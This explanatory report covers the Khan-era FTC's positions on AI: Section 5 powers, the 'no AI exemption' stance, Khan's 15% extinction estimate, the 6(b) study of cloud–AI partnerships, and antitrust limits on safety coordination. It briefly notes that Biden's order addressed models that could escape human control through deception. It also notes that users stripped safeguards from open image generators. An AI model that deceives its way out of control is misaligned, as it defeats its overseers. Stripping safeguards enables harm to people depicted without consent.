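# Public positions of the 2021–2025 FTC on artificial intelligence and catastrophic risk

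## What was the FTC of 2021–2025, and what power did it have over AI?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US government agency that enforces competition (antitrust) and consumer protection law. Lina Khan, a legal scholar, chaired it from June 2021 to January 2025. ChatGPT came out in the second year of her term, and from 2023 the agency issued statements, opened inquiries and brought cases about artificial intelligence. Most of that work concerned fraud, personal data and the market power of a few large firms, but Khan also spoke about the risk of extinction, and in November 2023 she put the chance that AI kills everyone at "maybe like 15%".

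In September 2026, well after Khan had left the FTC, AI companies sought relief from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. Their request made her record newly relevant, because she had taken the risk of disaster seriously and had spent her career distrusting arrangements among powerful firms. Whether those two attitudes are compatible depends partly on what the FTC had the power to do.

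### Commissioners and votes

The Commission has five seats. The President nominates each commissioner for a seven-year term, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party (FTC website). The President also picks the chair. In Khan's time the law let a president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection ended in June 2026, when the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold President Trump's firing of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Khan's Commission was therefore legally independent of the White House in a way its successor is not, though House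 Republicans accused it of working under Biden's influence.

A Commission decision takes a majority of the commissioners who participate in it, so a tied vote fails. The agency's rules of practice, available in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, set the quorum at a majority of the members in office who have not recused themselves. The Commission can therefore act with empty seats. The FTC's *Quorums* (2005) describes exceptions to the voting rule, noting that a statute or rule may require a larger majority and that the Commission may delegate some decisions.

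The chair has one vote, like every other commissioner, but has more influence because of the position's administrative powers. Under the organizational rules, reprinted by CustomsMobile, the chair runs the agency day to day, and the offices for policy planning, public affairs and technology report directly to the chair. Khan set up the technology office and hired data scientists, engineers and AI specialists to work with the lawyers.

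Khan lacked a Democratic majority for part of her time as chair, according to the dates in the FTC's *Commissioners, Chairwomen and Chairmen of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025). She began with three Democrats (herself, Slaughter and Rohit Chopra) and two Republicans (Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine Wilson). Chopra left in October 2021, and the Commission was split two to two until Alvaro Bedoya, a Democrat, joined in May 2022. Phillips left that October and Wilson on March 31, 2023, leaving only the three Democrats for almost a year. Two Republicans then joined, Melissa Holyoak on March 25, 2024 and Andrew Ferguson on April 2. Ferguson became chair on January 20, 2025, and the five served together until Khan left the Commission at the end of that month.

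The FTC had no Republican commissioners during the year in which it produced much of its AI record, including the joint statement of April 2023 and the compulsory information requests it sent to AI companies in January 2024. Unanimity in that year is therefore weak evidence that the parties agreed.

President Biden appointed Khan, who was 32 when she became commissioner and chair on the same day, June 15, 2021. She had become known as a law student for "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", a 2017 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. It argued that regulators who look mainly at prices miss much of the harm a dominant firm can do, especially online, where many services are free to users. Its example was Amazon, which had grown powerful while carefully staying within the rules as enforcers then read them.

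### The two halves of Section 5

Most of the FTC's power over AI comes from one provision, Section 5 of the FTC Act. It has two halves.

The consumer protection half bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. An AI company that lies about what its product can do clearly meets this definition. Unfairness is a separate charge that doesn't require a lie and is decided by a three-part statutory test of injury to consumers.

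The competition half of Section 5 bans "unfair methods of competition". In a memo on its own powers, the FTC (2025) counts any conduct that would violate the Sherman Act as an unfair method of competition. Section 1 of that older law forbids agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act itself, but if two AI developers made an agreement that broke section 1, the FTC could bring a case against it under Section 5.

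How far the competition half of Section 5 reaches beyond the Sherman Act is disputed, and the FTC changed its position under Khan. In 2015 the agency had promised to apply it using the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. In July 2021, weeks after Khan arrived, the Commission dropped that promise in a 3–2 party-line vote (FTC, 2021). It adopted a replacement in November 2022 by 3–1, with Wilson dissenting. The FTC said then that Congress had meant Section 5 to reach beyond the Sherman Act, and that tying it to the rule of reason contradicted the statute. In its stated policy, the Commission therefore claimed more room to act against cooperating rivals than its predecessor had.

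To use these powers, the agency can demand documents and testimony. It can also run a 6(b) study, in which it compels companies to supply information for research without accusing them of anything. When it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, it can bring a case before its own administrative judge, or ask a federal court to stop conduct that is under way or about to begin. Many companies settle by accepting an order. A company that violates a final order faces a civil penalty for each violation.

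The memo describes powers to investigate, sue and, for consumer protection, write rules, but these did not make the FTC a regulator for AI. The memo lists no power to license a model before release or to set a general safety standard for AI systems. The closest power is to issue a trade regulation rule, which defines a particular practice as unfair or deceptive for everyone. To start that process, the Commission must have reason to believe that the practice is already "prevalent", and it must then offer informal hearings with some cross-examination. This procedure suits a common abuse, such as a misleading sales pitch, much better than a harm that has not yet occurred. An order against a single company can be more demanding, but it must be based on a violation by that company.

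The FTC also cannot grant an antitrust exemption, which lets competitors agree on things the law would otherwise forbid. An exemption usually takes an act of Congress, though the FTC may recommend legislation. The Commission or its staff may advise a company that asks whether a plan looks lawful, but the Commission keeps the right to reconsider and withdraw that advice, under a rule that CustomsMobile also reprints. A favorable letter would not stop the Justice Department or a private plaintiff from suing under the Sherman Act.

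### Two views of what antitrust is for

Under the consumer welfare standard, antitrust judges a merger or an agreement by its effect on consumers, mainly through price, output and quality. Courts and agencies moved toward it from the late 1970s, influenced by scholars associated with the University of Chicago. Part of its appeal is that it limits officials' discretion. In *Lina Khan's Vision of Capitalism*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, the economist and co-host Luigi Zingales says one reason the standard took hold was to prevent cases that only served a political vendetta, of the kind Richard Nixon once ordered. Zingales adds that the standard is broader than its critics sometimes suggest, since a fall in quality counts as harm even when prices stay the same.

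Neo-Brandeisians reply that concentrated private power is itself a harm, whatever happens to prices. They take their name from Louis Brandeis, the early twentieth-century Supreme Court justice who warned against the "curse of bigness". Khan belongs to this school, though she tends to defend it as fidelity to the statutes. In the same episode she describes the antitrust laws as a system of checks and balances for commerce, and says that the shift in the 1980s came from officials declining to enforce what Congress had written. Opponents called her approach "hipster antitrust" and said that it protected competitors at the expense of consumers. Zingales, who is sympathetic, thinks both sides exaggerate how Brandeisian she was in office, where most of her cases rested on conventional grounds. He also worries that vaguer criteria make antitrust enforcement easier for a vindictive administration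 to abuse. The disagreement matters for AI because many AI products are cheap or free and improve quickly, so the market can look healthy when judged on price and quality. A Neo-Brandeisian will still ask who controls the chips and data centers, and what those owners can do to everyone who depends on them.

### Catastrophic risk and safety coordination

Two other terms come from the debate about AI safety and do not appear in the FTC Act. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or human extinction, either because someone misuses it, for instance to make a biological weapon, or because people lose control of it. "P(doom)" is an informal name for a person's estimate of that probability, such as Khan's 15%.

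Safety coordination is joint action by competing developers to reduce the risk. It matters most among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It can mean two companies sharing the results of a dangerous-capability test, or five agreeing to delay their next models by six months. The delay will worry an antitrust lawyer far more, because on its face it is a deal between rivals to hold back a product.

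### How much authority each kind of statement has

The 15% figure, the most famous remark of Khan's term on this subject, is among the least authoritative. Interpreting the record properly requires knowing who approved each item and what legal effect it had.

Commission votes and orders carry the most weight. A final order binds the company that receives it, and a 6(b) order requires its recipient to respond. A policy statement is weaker, even after a vote. The FTC says its guidance documents lack the force of law and are "advisory in nature", but a vote shows that a majority of commissioners supported the text.

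Joint agency statements rank next. In April 2023, Khan and officials from the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission pledged to apply their existing laws to automated systems. Khan said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", the FTC reported. Such a pledge publicly commits the officials who make it and signals what their agencies will pursue, but it creates no new duty for anyone.

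Staff reports and blog posts rank below these. They are often the most detailed documents in the record, and the staff who write them have access to evidence that outsiders lack. But commissioners do not adopt a staff finding just by letting staff publish it. The chair's speeches and articles rank next. They are prepared texts, so they are a fair guide to her considered view. Her answers in interviews rank below those.

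An interview answer from the chair cannot bind the agency, which acts only through votes, and the chair has one vote out of as many as five. The answer contains no order that a company could comply with or appeal, and the next chair may ignore it. It does have some practical weight, since the chair directs the staff and has a large say in what they work on. An unscripted answer may also be better evidence of what Khan herself believed about extinction than a document that several offices have edited.

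Remarks made after January 2025 should be treated separately. Khan returned to academic life, and in July 2026 she also became chair of New York City's Economic Development Corporation. That month she told the economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *Lina Khan on AI and More*, that the FTC had had "various investigations underway" into AI markets and had heard complaints about the chipmaker Nvidia and the big cloud companies. She was in a position to know, but the FTC generally keeps its investigations secret until it files a complaint, so outsiders can check little of her recollection.

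### Main documents and remarks, 2023–2025

- April 2023: joint statement by Khan and officials from three other federal bodies on automated systems.
- May 2023: Khan's article in the *New York Times*, "We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How."
- June 2023: FTC staff blog post on competition concerns in generative AI.
- November 2023: Khan's "maybe like 15%", in an interview.
- January 2024: Commission vote to send 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.
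- July 2024: staff blog post on open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download; joint statement with the Justice Department and the European and British competition authorities on generative AI.
- September 2024: "Operation AI Comply", a group of five enforcement actions over deceptive uses of AI and claims about it.
- December 2024: Commission vote, 3–2, to withdraw the federal guidelines on collaboration among competitors.
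- January 2025: staff report on the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, drawing on the 6(b) study.

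## What did "no AI exemption" mean?

At a press event on April 25, 2023, Khan said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", and she kept using the phrase, with small changes, for at least a year. The wording was her own and does not appear in the joint statement that she and three other officials published that day, although they made much the same point in drier language.

In the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Khan, Rohit Chopra (by then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau), Kristen Clarke of the Justice Department and Charlotte Burrows of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission wrote that their existing powers cover automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". They gave examples from each agency. Chopra's bureau had told lenders that they could not defend an unlawful credit decision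 by calling the technology too complex, opaque or new. The Justice Department had argued in court that the Fair Housing Act covers algorithms that screen tenants. The FTC had warned companies about tools with discriminatory effects and AI claims they could not support.

The joint statement was mostly about discrimination, but Khan's own comments that day ranged more widely. In its press release, the FTC quoted her saying that AI tools already "turbocharge fraud and automate discrimination". O'Brien (2023), in *FTC Chair Lina Khan says she will 'not hesitate to crack down'*, reported that she also worried about scammers using convincing fake content to deceive people on a large scale, and that she warned that established companies might "crush, absorb or otherwise unlawfully restrain" newcomers. Khan therefore had both halves of Section 5, consumer protection and competition, in mind from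 the first day.

### From fraud to price fixing

Eight days later, in *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* (2023), published in the *New York Times*, Khan wrote that AI tools "are not exempt from existing rules". Despite the title, she proposed no new statute. She argued that the FTC already had the jurisdiction it needed to deal with collusion, monopolization, mergers and price discrimination in the AI sector. Her concern about collusion was that the software companies use to set prices can help them keep prices unfairly high. On fraud, she said the agency would look at the "upstream firms" that enable scammers as well as at the scammers, which warned AI developers that they could face scrutiny too.

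The phrase came up again on October 4, at an FTC roundtable on generative AI and creative work. It is not in Khan's prepared text, *Remarks of Chair Khan* (2023), but she added it when she spoke, according to *FTC Chair Lina Khan*, a report by the law firm Mintz. The prepared text gives the reasoning behind it. Khan recalled that Congress created the FTC in 1914, after railroads had opened new markets to farmers but also left many of them dependent on a single company that could raise its rates at will. She said part of the agency's job was to keep the rules of fair dealing in force as technology changed. That day she named the laws on unfair methods of competition or collusion, discrimination, and deception, according to Orrick's *FTC roundtable on generative AI and the creative economy* (2023).

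Khan's prepared text for her November 2 appearance at Stanford, *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2023), included the phrase "no AI exemption" and referred to "the laws on the books". The university's account, *FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I.* (Crawford, 2023), inserts the word "antitrust" in brackets, which makes her claim narrower than in her text.

Khan was most specific in April 2024, when she told an antitrust conference in Washington that there was no AI exemption from the laws against collusion, price fixing, monopolization and fraud, according to Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants*. Across the street, executives from Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were asking regulators for lighter oversight. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, warned regulators not to "fight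 the last war", and OpenAI's antitrust counsel said the market was highly competitive and costs were falling. Khan said companies were trying to "dazzle" policymakers.

Her list no longer included discrimination, which had been prominent a year earlier, in April 2023. It now began with the laws against collusion and price fixing, which deal with agreements between rivals. Nothing in her remarks suggests that she was thinking of AI developers agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement would have to comply with those laws.

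### The mistakes of Web 2.0

Khan insisted on acting early because of her reading of recent history. In her *Times* article she compared generative AI with Web 2.0, the wave of online services that companies such as Facebook and Google built in the mid-2000s. The services looked free, but companies made money from them by tracking their users, and protected their position by buying or locking out companies that threatened it. The FTC later found reason to believe that several of them had broken the law, but by then a few companies were dominant and surveillance had become the normal way to do business online. Khan thought different policies could have prevented this. She cited IBM and AT&T as evidence that government pressure can help innovation. IBM began selling software separately from its hardware under antitrust scrutiny in the late 1960s, and the government made AT&T open up its patents.

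Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, recounted in *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (Levine, 2023) that the Commission voted 3–2 in 2000 to ask Congress for privacy legislation. Less than eighteen months later, it dropped the request and relied on companies to regulate themselves, while checking that they kept to their own privacy policies. It asked Congress again in 2012, but there was still no comprehensive privacy statute in September 2023. Levine, who was giving his own views and not the Commission's, called these choices "grave mistakes".

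Levine still thought self-regulation could work if it had clear aims, an independent body to write and enforce the rules, and, above all, a legal framework underneath and an outside enforcer to apply it. He thought AI lacked some of these, since people did not yet agree even on the aims. He was talking about privacy, transparency and creators' rights, but his conditions, if applied to safety coordination, would rule out a scheme that AI developers ran entirely by themselves.

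Critics read the same history differently. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Keep the FTC's Hands off Artificial Intelligence* points to the free services and the huge expansion of speech that the period brought, and doubts that life was better before Uber or Amazon Prime. That is a fair point, but it doesn't quite answer Khan's argument that Americans could have had these benefits with less surveillance and concentration. Neither side can test that claim directly.

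### Three claims in one phrase

Khan's phrase combines three claims of unequal strength: one about what the law covers, one about who has to act, and one about excuses.

**Existing statutes cover AI because they apply regardless of the technology used.** This is the most secure of the three. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices regardless of the tools used, so a false claim about a chatbot is unlawful for the same reason as a false claim about a diet pill. Commissioner Slaughter told the October roundtable that the Act's prohibitions apply to AI as much as to every other new technology of the past century. Even critics of the agency accepted this. Jung (2024), a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, quoted Khan's phrase on a slide and added that the FTC's powers apply to AI, "period". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who accused Khan of overreach, agreed in a statement from the Senate Commerce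 Committee that many existing laws already govern how people use AI, citing the Civil Rights Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

But a law can cover a technology and still be hard to enforce against it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that policymakers spent a decade designing their methods around predictive AI, the kind that scores a loan application or a job candidate. Generative AI differs in how developers train it, what it produces and how many companies stand between the developer and the user, so enforcing even existing laws will take new tools, according to the paper. The examples in the joint statement fit this pattern, since lending, tenant screening and hiring are all mainly predictive uses. "No exemption" means that a company can be liable, but an investigator still has to work out which company in a long chain is responsible for what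 a model did.

**Agencies need not wait for Congress** to act against conduct that the law already bans. But Khan also asked Congress for help more than once. At a Manhattan bookstore, answering questions about her article, she said that AI companies were not operating in a regulatory vacuum. In the same conversation, CIO Dive reported, she supported a federal privacy law as long as it set a minimum and left states free to go further. At Stanford she called on Congress to let the FTC recover money for people who had been defrauded, a power that the Supreme Court had curtailed in 2021. She said the law does less to deter scammers if they can keep what they took.

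Her colleagues took the same view. Slaughter said that advances in AI might create "gaps in the law that need to be filled", and Levine promised that the agency would tell Congress when its tools fell short. Their position was to enforce existing law now and ask for more powers where necessary. The best argument for it is Levine's account of the privacy debate, since anyone who decided in 2000 to wait for a federal privacy statute would still have been waiting in 2023.

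**Promised innovation does not excuse a violation.** Khan usually paired this point with the phrase "no AI exemption", warning that "claims of innovation must not be cover for lawbreaking". The principle is legally correct, but it settles fewer cases than it seems to, because a court or the Commission often considers a new product's benefits when deciding whether there has been a violation at all. Both the unfairness test and the rule of reason involve weighing harms against benefits, so a useful innovation can count in a company's favor.

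The warning applies most strongly where the law allows little or no such balancing, as with outright fraud or price fixing. Two companies that fix prices cannot defend themselves by citing the quality of their products. Khan made a similar argument about companies that invoked a social cause.

### What Biden asked of the FTC

President Biden adopted part of this position in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he signed on October 30, three days before Khan's Stanford talk. He wrote that using a new technology such as AI "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". In the section on competition, he told agencies working on AI policy to address concentrated control of key inputs and to stop unlawful collusion. He also "encouraged" the FTC to consider, as it saw fit, whether to use its existing powers, including rulemaking, to ensure fair competition in AI and to protect consumers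 and workers from harm.

The soft wording reflects the agency's legal position at the time. The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators such as the FTC, so Biden's instructions to agencies did not bind it. He also gave the FTC no new authority, since only Congress could do that. The request amounted to public support for what Khan was already saying.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, as he later confirmed to Congress in *House Document 119-28*. Three days later, he told agencies to review their actions under it and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own policy, according to DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026). The revocation withdrew a White House request to the FTC but did not change Section 5, so the agency kept all of its powers.

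The idea that old law covers AI also survived the change of president. In December 2025, Trump directed the FTC's chair to issue a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* uses "shall", whereas Biden had only encouraged the FTC to act. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the statement had to set out when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the truthful outputs of AI models. Khan and Trump both assumed that Section 5 applied to AI, though Khan wanted to use it against companies and Trump against state regulation of AI.

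### Were companies left guessing?

Critics complained that Khan was stretching old statutes beyond what Congress meant, and that companies could not tell what she thought those statutes required.

Cruz made the first complaint in September 2023, when the FTC was investigating OpenAI. He told Khan in a letter that Congress had never explicitly authorized the agency to review large language models and that doing so might infringe on protected speech, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *Sen. Cruz Seeks Answers on FTC's Lawless Attempt at Regulating AI*. CPO Magazine reported that Khan also faced a challenge at a congressional hearing over whether the FTC could investigate what were essentially defamation claims, traditionally a matter for state law.

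The second complaint came partly from readers of the *Times* article. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly* found little of the promised "here's how" beyond a call for enforcers to be vigilant. In November 2024, Szóka and Jung (2024), both of TechFreedom, made the point constructively, asking the FTC to gather its work on AI into one formal document, with explanations that cited its enforcement actions, and to take public comment. Without such a document, a company had to piece together the agency's view from speeches, blog posts and settlements.

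Khan answered the charge of stretching the Act by saying that Congress had wanted a general law. Legislators in 1914 could not list every future abuse, so they wrote broad prohibitions and created an agency to apply them. Jung had reservations, but he also credited the Act's flexibility with letting the Commission protect consumers as technology changes. On uncertainty, Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Chair Warns Artificial Intelligence Industry of Vigorous Enforcement* (2023) reported shortly before the roundtable that Khan favored simpler rules that would help companies stay out of trouble. Levine pointed to proposed rules against impersonation and fake reviews, which would specify in advance some prohibited uses of AI.

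These replies work well for ordinary cases, since no company needs a guidance document to learn that it may not lie to customers or fix prices with a rival. They work less well where it is unclear how the law applies, as it was in some of the agency's own work. Levine himself described a recent case as the FTC's first to challenge discrimination under the FTC Act, so the agency was applying the old statute in a new way in one of the two areas Khan stressed most in April 2023. A frontier developer that wanted to know whether it could share dangerous-capability results with a competitor would have learned very little from "no AI exemption" except that antitrust law applied.

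### Exemptions and extinction

Khan was describing existing law. Whether Congress should change it is a separate question, which one bill had already raised. On September 19, 2023, two weeks before the roundtable, Representative Deborah Ross introduced the Protect Working Musicians Act. According to Mintz, the bill would have made it lawful under the antitrust laws and the FTC Act for independent musicians to negotiate jointly with AI developers and, in some circumstances, to jointly refuse them a license. This antitrust exemption was prompted by AI, but it was for the musicians rather than the developers. Khan did not mention the bill in her prepared remarks. Someone could consistently say that there is no AI exemption in current law and support this bill, or support an exemption that would let developers coordinate on safety.

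Khan and her fellow officials did not mention catastrophic risk in any of the texts that set out this position: the joint statement and press release of April 2023, the *Times* article, and the prepared remarks for the roundtable and for Stanford, even though she spoke at Stanford in the same month as she gave her 15% estimate. The closest passage is a line in the joint statement recalling an FTC warning against deploying AI "before taking steps to assess and mitigate risks", which appears alongside warnings about biased tools and unsupported claims. When the *Times* article came out, Bove (2023), in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, contrasted her concern about a few powerful companies with the fear that AI might overpower its creators.

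Biden's order did deal with such dangers. It defined a class of models that could, for example, help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, or escape human control through deception. Biden told the Commerce Department to write guidelines for testing these models, and the Energy Department to build tools to evaluate nuclear, biological and chemical threats. His request to the FTC was about competition, consumers and workers.

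## What did the FTC say about competition in generative AI?

On June 29, 2023, four months before Biden asked the FTC to consider competition in AI, staff in its Bureau of Competition and Office of Technology published a blog post called *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*. They argued that generative AI depends on a few inputs, and that a company controlling one of them could hold back everyone else who needs it. If businesses came to rely on the technology, that company could gain influence over a large part of the economy.

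The post committed no commissioner to anything, but most of the agency's later work on AI competition followed its outline.

### Data, talent and computing power

Developers of generative AI first train a base model on a very large dataset (pretraining), then adapt it to a purpose such as answering questions (fine-tuning). Pretraining usually takes far more data and computing power than fine-tuning, so it is the stage most likely to stop a newcomer.

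FTC staff thought established companies had a head start on data. A big platform has years of information from its own users and has already built tools for collecting more from the web. The gap may be widest in fields such as health care and finance, where useful data is regulated and hard to get. A model can also improve as more people use it, and a better model attracts more users, which can widen the gap further. Staff were concerned about the barrier that large data holdings create for other companies, but added that simply having a lot of data is not illegal.

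That barrier had probably grown by 2025, when FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on the agency's 6(b) study of AI partnerships. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), which staff calculated was equal to roughly 112 million novels. Developers had already used a large portion of the public internet. Once they all have the same public text, private data matters more, and the owners of large platforms hold a great deal of it.

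The second input is talent. Few people know how to build these models, so a powerful company can weaken its rivals by hiring those people and making it hard for them to leave. Staff were especially worried about non-compete clauses, which bar workers from joining a competitor. The FTC had proposed restricting these clauses in January 2023. But in some of the best-known deals of 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of the startups Inflection, Adept and Character.AI respectively, and licensed the startups' technology without buying the companies. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, and Character.AI's former chief executive became one of three people leading work on Google's Gemini models. Banning non-competes would not have prevented these deals, since the people involved were already free to move.

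Computing power was the most important input in the agency's later work. Pretraining requires many specialized chips. Most newcomers rent them from cloud companies, and only a handful of those companies offer enough. In 2023, demand was so high that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were reportedly limiting supply to customers. Staff also saw a risk of concentration among chip designers. The FTC had already sued to stop Nvidia's proposed $40 billion purchase of one such designer, Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the deal in 2022.

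Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training a base model, and with some techniques a developer can do it on consumer hardware. But it requires a base model, and a company without one must build its own, make a deal with a company that has one, or use an open model. Companies that control computing power could therefore come to control base models, and then influence the products built on them. The cost of training base models was also rising quickly. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the models then in training cost about $1 billion each, and he expected $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

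In 2023, FTC staff thought these costs might leave a few incumbents in control of the best base models, but that open models and smaller, cheaper ones could change this. They had already seen open image generators quickly overtake the proprietary ones that inspired them.

### From an input to a market

FTC staff described several ways a company could use its control of an input to harm competition. Under *tying*, a seller lets customers have one product only if they also buy another. Under *bundling*, it sells several products as one package. If an office software company adds a chatbot to its package, companies that sell chatbots separately have to persuade its customers to pay for a second one. *Exclusive dealing* keeps a customer or supplier from working with competitors. Under *discriminatory access*, a seller gives competitors worse terms for the input than it gives itself or its partners.

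An incumbent can also buy a young rival before it becomes a threat. In 2021 the FTC reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had completed 616 acquisitions over about a decade without having to notify the antitrust agencies in advance. That number does not show how many of the acquired companies would have become serious competitors.

Staff called the last tactic "open first, closed later". A company gives its technology away to attract users, data and outside developers, then closes it once those users and developers depend on it. A company cannot take back copies of an AI model that people have already downloaded, but it can keep the next version to itself, and a model that nobody updates soon becomes outdated.

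Suppose a cloud company rents out AI chips and also sells its own chatbot for $20 a month. A startup sells a competing chatbot at the same price and pays the cloud company $12 per subscriber for computing, which leaves it $8 for everything else. If the cloud company raises its charge to $16, the startup is left with $4 and its competitor gets the other $4. When chips are scarce, the cloud company can do similar damage without raising its price by letting its own engineers train their next model while the startup waits. It can also include its chatbot in software that the startup's customers already use. If the startup tries to leave, it may have to pay a large "egress fee" to move its data to another cloud. The startup could fail even if customers prefer its chatbot.

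None of these steps is automatically illegal. A supplier may have good reasons to raise prices in a shortage or to serve its largest customers first, and US courts seldom force a company to supply a competitor. An enforcer using the Sherman Act would need to show market power and harm to competition, though Khan's Commission thought Section 5 gave it broader authority.

Like the cloud company in the example, Amazon, Microsoft and Google each rent out chips, make their own models and run a service that gives customers access to other companies' models. Amazon's service, Bedrock, offers Anthropic's Claude alongside Amazon's own models, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

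### The study and the joint statement

In January 2024, the Commission voted 3–0 to examine these relationships by sending 6(b) orders to the five companies in the three largest partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC gave the companies 45 days to respond.

The FTC asked for the agreements, the strategic reasons for them, and details of how much influence each cloud company had over its partner, including over product launches, prices and hiring. The companies also had to provide their analyses of the effect on competition, documents since January 2022 on exclusivity and privileged access, and anything they had given to other governments conducting similar inquiries. They supplied information until September 2024.

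In 2024, Khan signed a statement with Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and the heads of competition enforcement in the European Union and Britain. *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) repeated much of the 2023 staff post. The officials warned that a few companies might control the key inputs, that incumbents might extend their power into AI, and that major firms might use partnerships to "undermine or coopt competitive threats". They also warned that writers, artists and other creators could get a worse deal if only a few AI companies were buying their work.

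The officials favored fair dealing, choice among products and suppliers, and interoperability, the ability of different companies' products to work together. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law or commit to a joint case. In its press release, the FTC stressed that American decisions would remain independent.

### What the partnerships contained

FTC staff published their findings on January 17, 2025, and counted more than $20 billion of investment across the three partnerships. The figures below come from public reporting that the staff collected. Amazon's $8 billion includes a second $4 billion investment from November 2024. The spending commitment shown for Anthropic excludes any commitment that came with that second investment.

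| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | AI developer's commitment to spend on its cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investors were therefore due to get much of their money back, which staff called "circular spending". Anthropic had reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, as much as Amazon's first investment, and it had promised Google more than Google had invested. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one company listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. According to another document, the cloud company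 could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

The developers needed to buy computing power in any case, and some of them got discounts much larger than the ones cloud companies advertise. They also gained technical help and access to the cloud companies' business customers. In return, they accepted contractual limits. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and at least one developer could not release a new model directly to customers before offering it on its partner's cloud. Switching clouds can also be technically difficult, since software written for one company's chips may not run on another's. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving seventeen months later.

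The most striking findings were about what cloud companies could learn from their partners. One could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. One document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model became competitive. This is better evidence than anything in the 2023 post because it shows that cloud companies planned to compete with the businesses they supplied and invested in.

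Staff found weaker evidence that the partnerships left other developers short of chips. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed computing power for short periods. Another document included a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were "hoarding" chips. But there was a general shortage at the time, and staff did not know whether that company's capacity for startups had since improved. They also had no information from other developers or cloud companies. They said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. Britain's competition authority had investigated Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's deal with Inflection, and had closed all three cases.

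In a blog post accompanying the report, FTC staff listed unanswered questions, including how cloud companies might steer customers toward their own models and what advantages these companies gained from being investor, intermediary and competitor at once.

### The partial dissent

All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, according to the FTC, but both Republicans objected to its chapter on "areas to watch", which discussed how the partnerships might limit access to chips and talent, lock developers in and give cloud companies an information advantage.

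Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the chapter speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about those partnerships. Staff had made much the same point when they wrote that an analysis of the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope. His criticism of the predictions is fair, but it does not apply to the findings about contracts and internal documents, which he praised as valuable.

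Ferguson also shared some of Khan's suspicion of the large technology companies. He thought AI might be the biggest challenge yet to their dominance, and he wanted the Commission to prevent them from controlling AI developers to weaken that challenge. He was equally worried that regulators would act too hastily and "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle", or drive it to hostile countries. Three days later he became chair. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* that the report's significance under the new administration was uncertain.

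### Safety and cooperation in these texts

In the 2023 post, staff mentioned one kind of misuse. Malicious users had removed the output restrictions that developers built into open image generators, in order to make intimate images of people without their consent. Staff treated this as a drawback of open models, which they otherwise saw as a promising source of competition. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or any other catastrophic risk.

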